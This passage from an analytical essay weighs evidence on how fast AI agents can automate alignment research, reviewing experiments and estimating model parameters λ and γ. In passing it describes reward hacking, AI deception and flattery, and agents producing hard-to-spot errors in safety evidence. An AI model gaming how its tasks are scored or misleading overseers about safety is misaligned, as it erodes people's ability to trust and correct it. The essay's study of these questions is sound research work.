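This doesn't mean that alignment research in general has become four times cheaper. Anthropic's technical report notes that this task can be scored automatically, unlike most alignment research. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reports that the gains vanished on a production model.

A later experiment had better results outside its original setting. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents tried to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The version of the study on Anthropic's website, *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), reports that the best method against deception still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The agents' best methods could also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up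 to eight hours to develop one. That comparison was somewhat unfair to the researchers, who got one attempt each, while the agents could keep improving their methods against the benchmarks.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that humans still play a pivotal role in designing benchmarks with AI agents, especially in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents aren't good enough at locating reward hacking, where an AI exploits how a task is scored instead of doing it. If AI speeds up only the parts of research that a computer can score, the remaining parts will limit progress, and λ for the whole field could be much lower than these experiments suggest.

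*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents could produce evidence that a dangerous system is safe, containing errors that are harder to find than those in human research, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. In a threshold model, people would then believe they had reached D when they had not. A funder who measured λ by the amount of research produced would get a high value and might stop spending too early.

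### Evidence for the value of γ

None of these models estimates γ from data, but we can roughly infer the value each implies. Gan cites an estimate that AI training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If we measure capability by training compute and attribute all of Cook and Corlouer's depreciation to its growth, γ is 0.03 / ln 4, or about 0.02.

| Model | Measure of capability | Implied γ |
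|---|---|---|
| Cook and Corlouer | Training compute | 0.02 |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Level of technology | 1.3, falling towards 1 |
| Gan, second half of the capability scale | Compute | 3.2 |
| Gan, second half of the capability scale | Speed of AI research | 0.8 |

Even the highest depreciation rate in Cook and Corlouer's range, a 20% loss of relevance each year, gives only 0.14. If D rises in proportion to training compute, their rate is therefore far too low.

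The two values for Gan describe the same scenario using different measures of capability. Over those last three months, the knowledge required nearly triples, while compute grows by 40% and AI research becomes 3.7 times as fast. Readers therefore can't interpret a value of γ without knowing how the modeller measures capability.

The inputs behind the table also rest on weak evidence. Cook guessed the depreciation rate, Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α and β partly to make their graph clear, and Gan fitted the scenario to judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan says nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

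The August experiment comes closest to a direct test. Its method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large, which suggests that γ is low for problems people can already recognise and measure. The result is much weaker evidence about problems that appear only in more capable systems, which are the main reason to expect a high γ. To estimate γ properly, researchers would need to record how much work it takes to bring each new generation of models to the same standard of safety.
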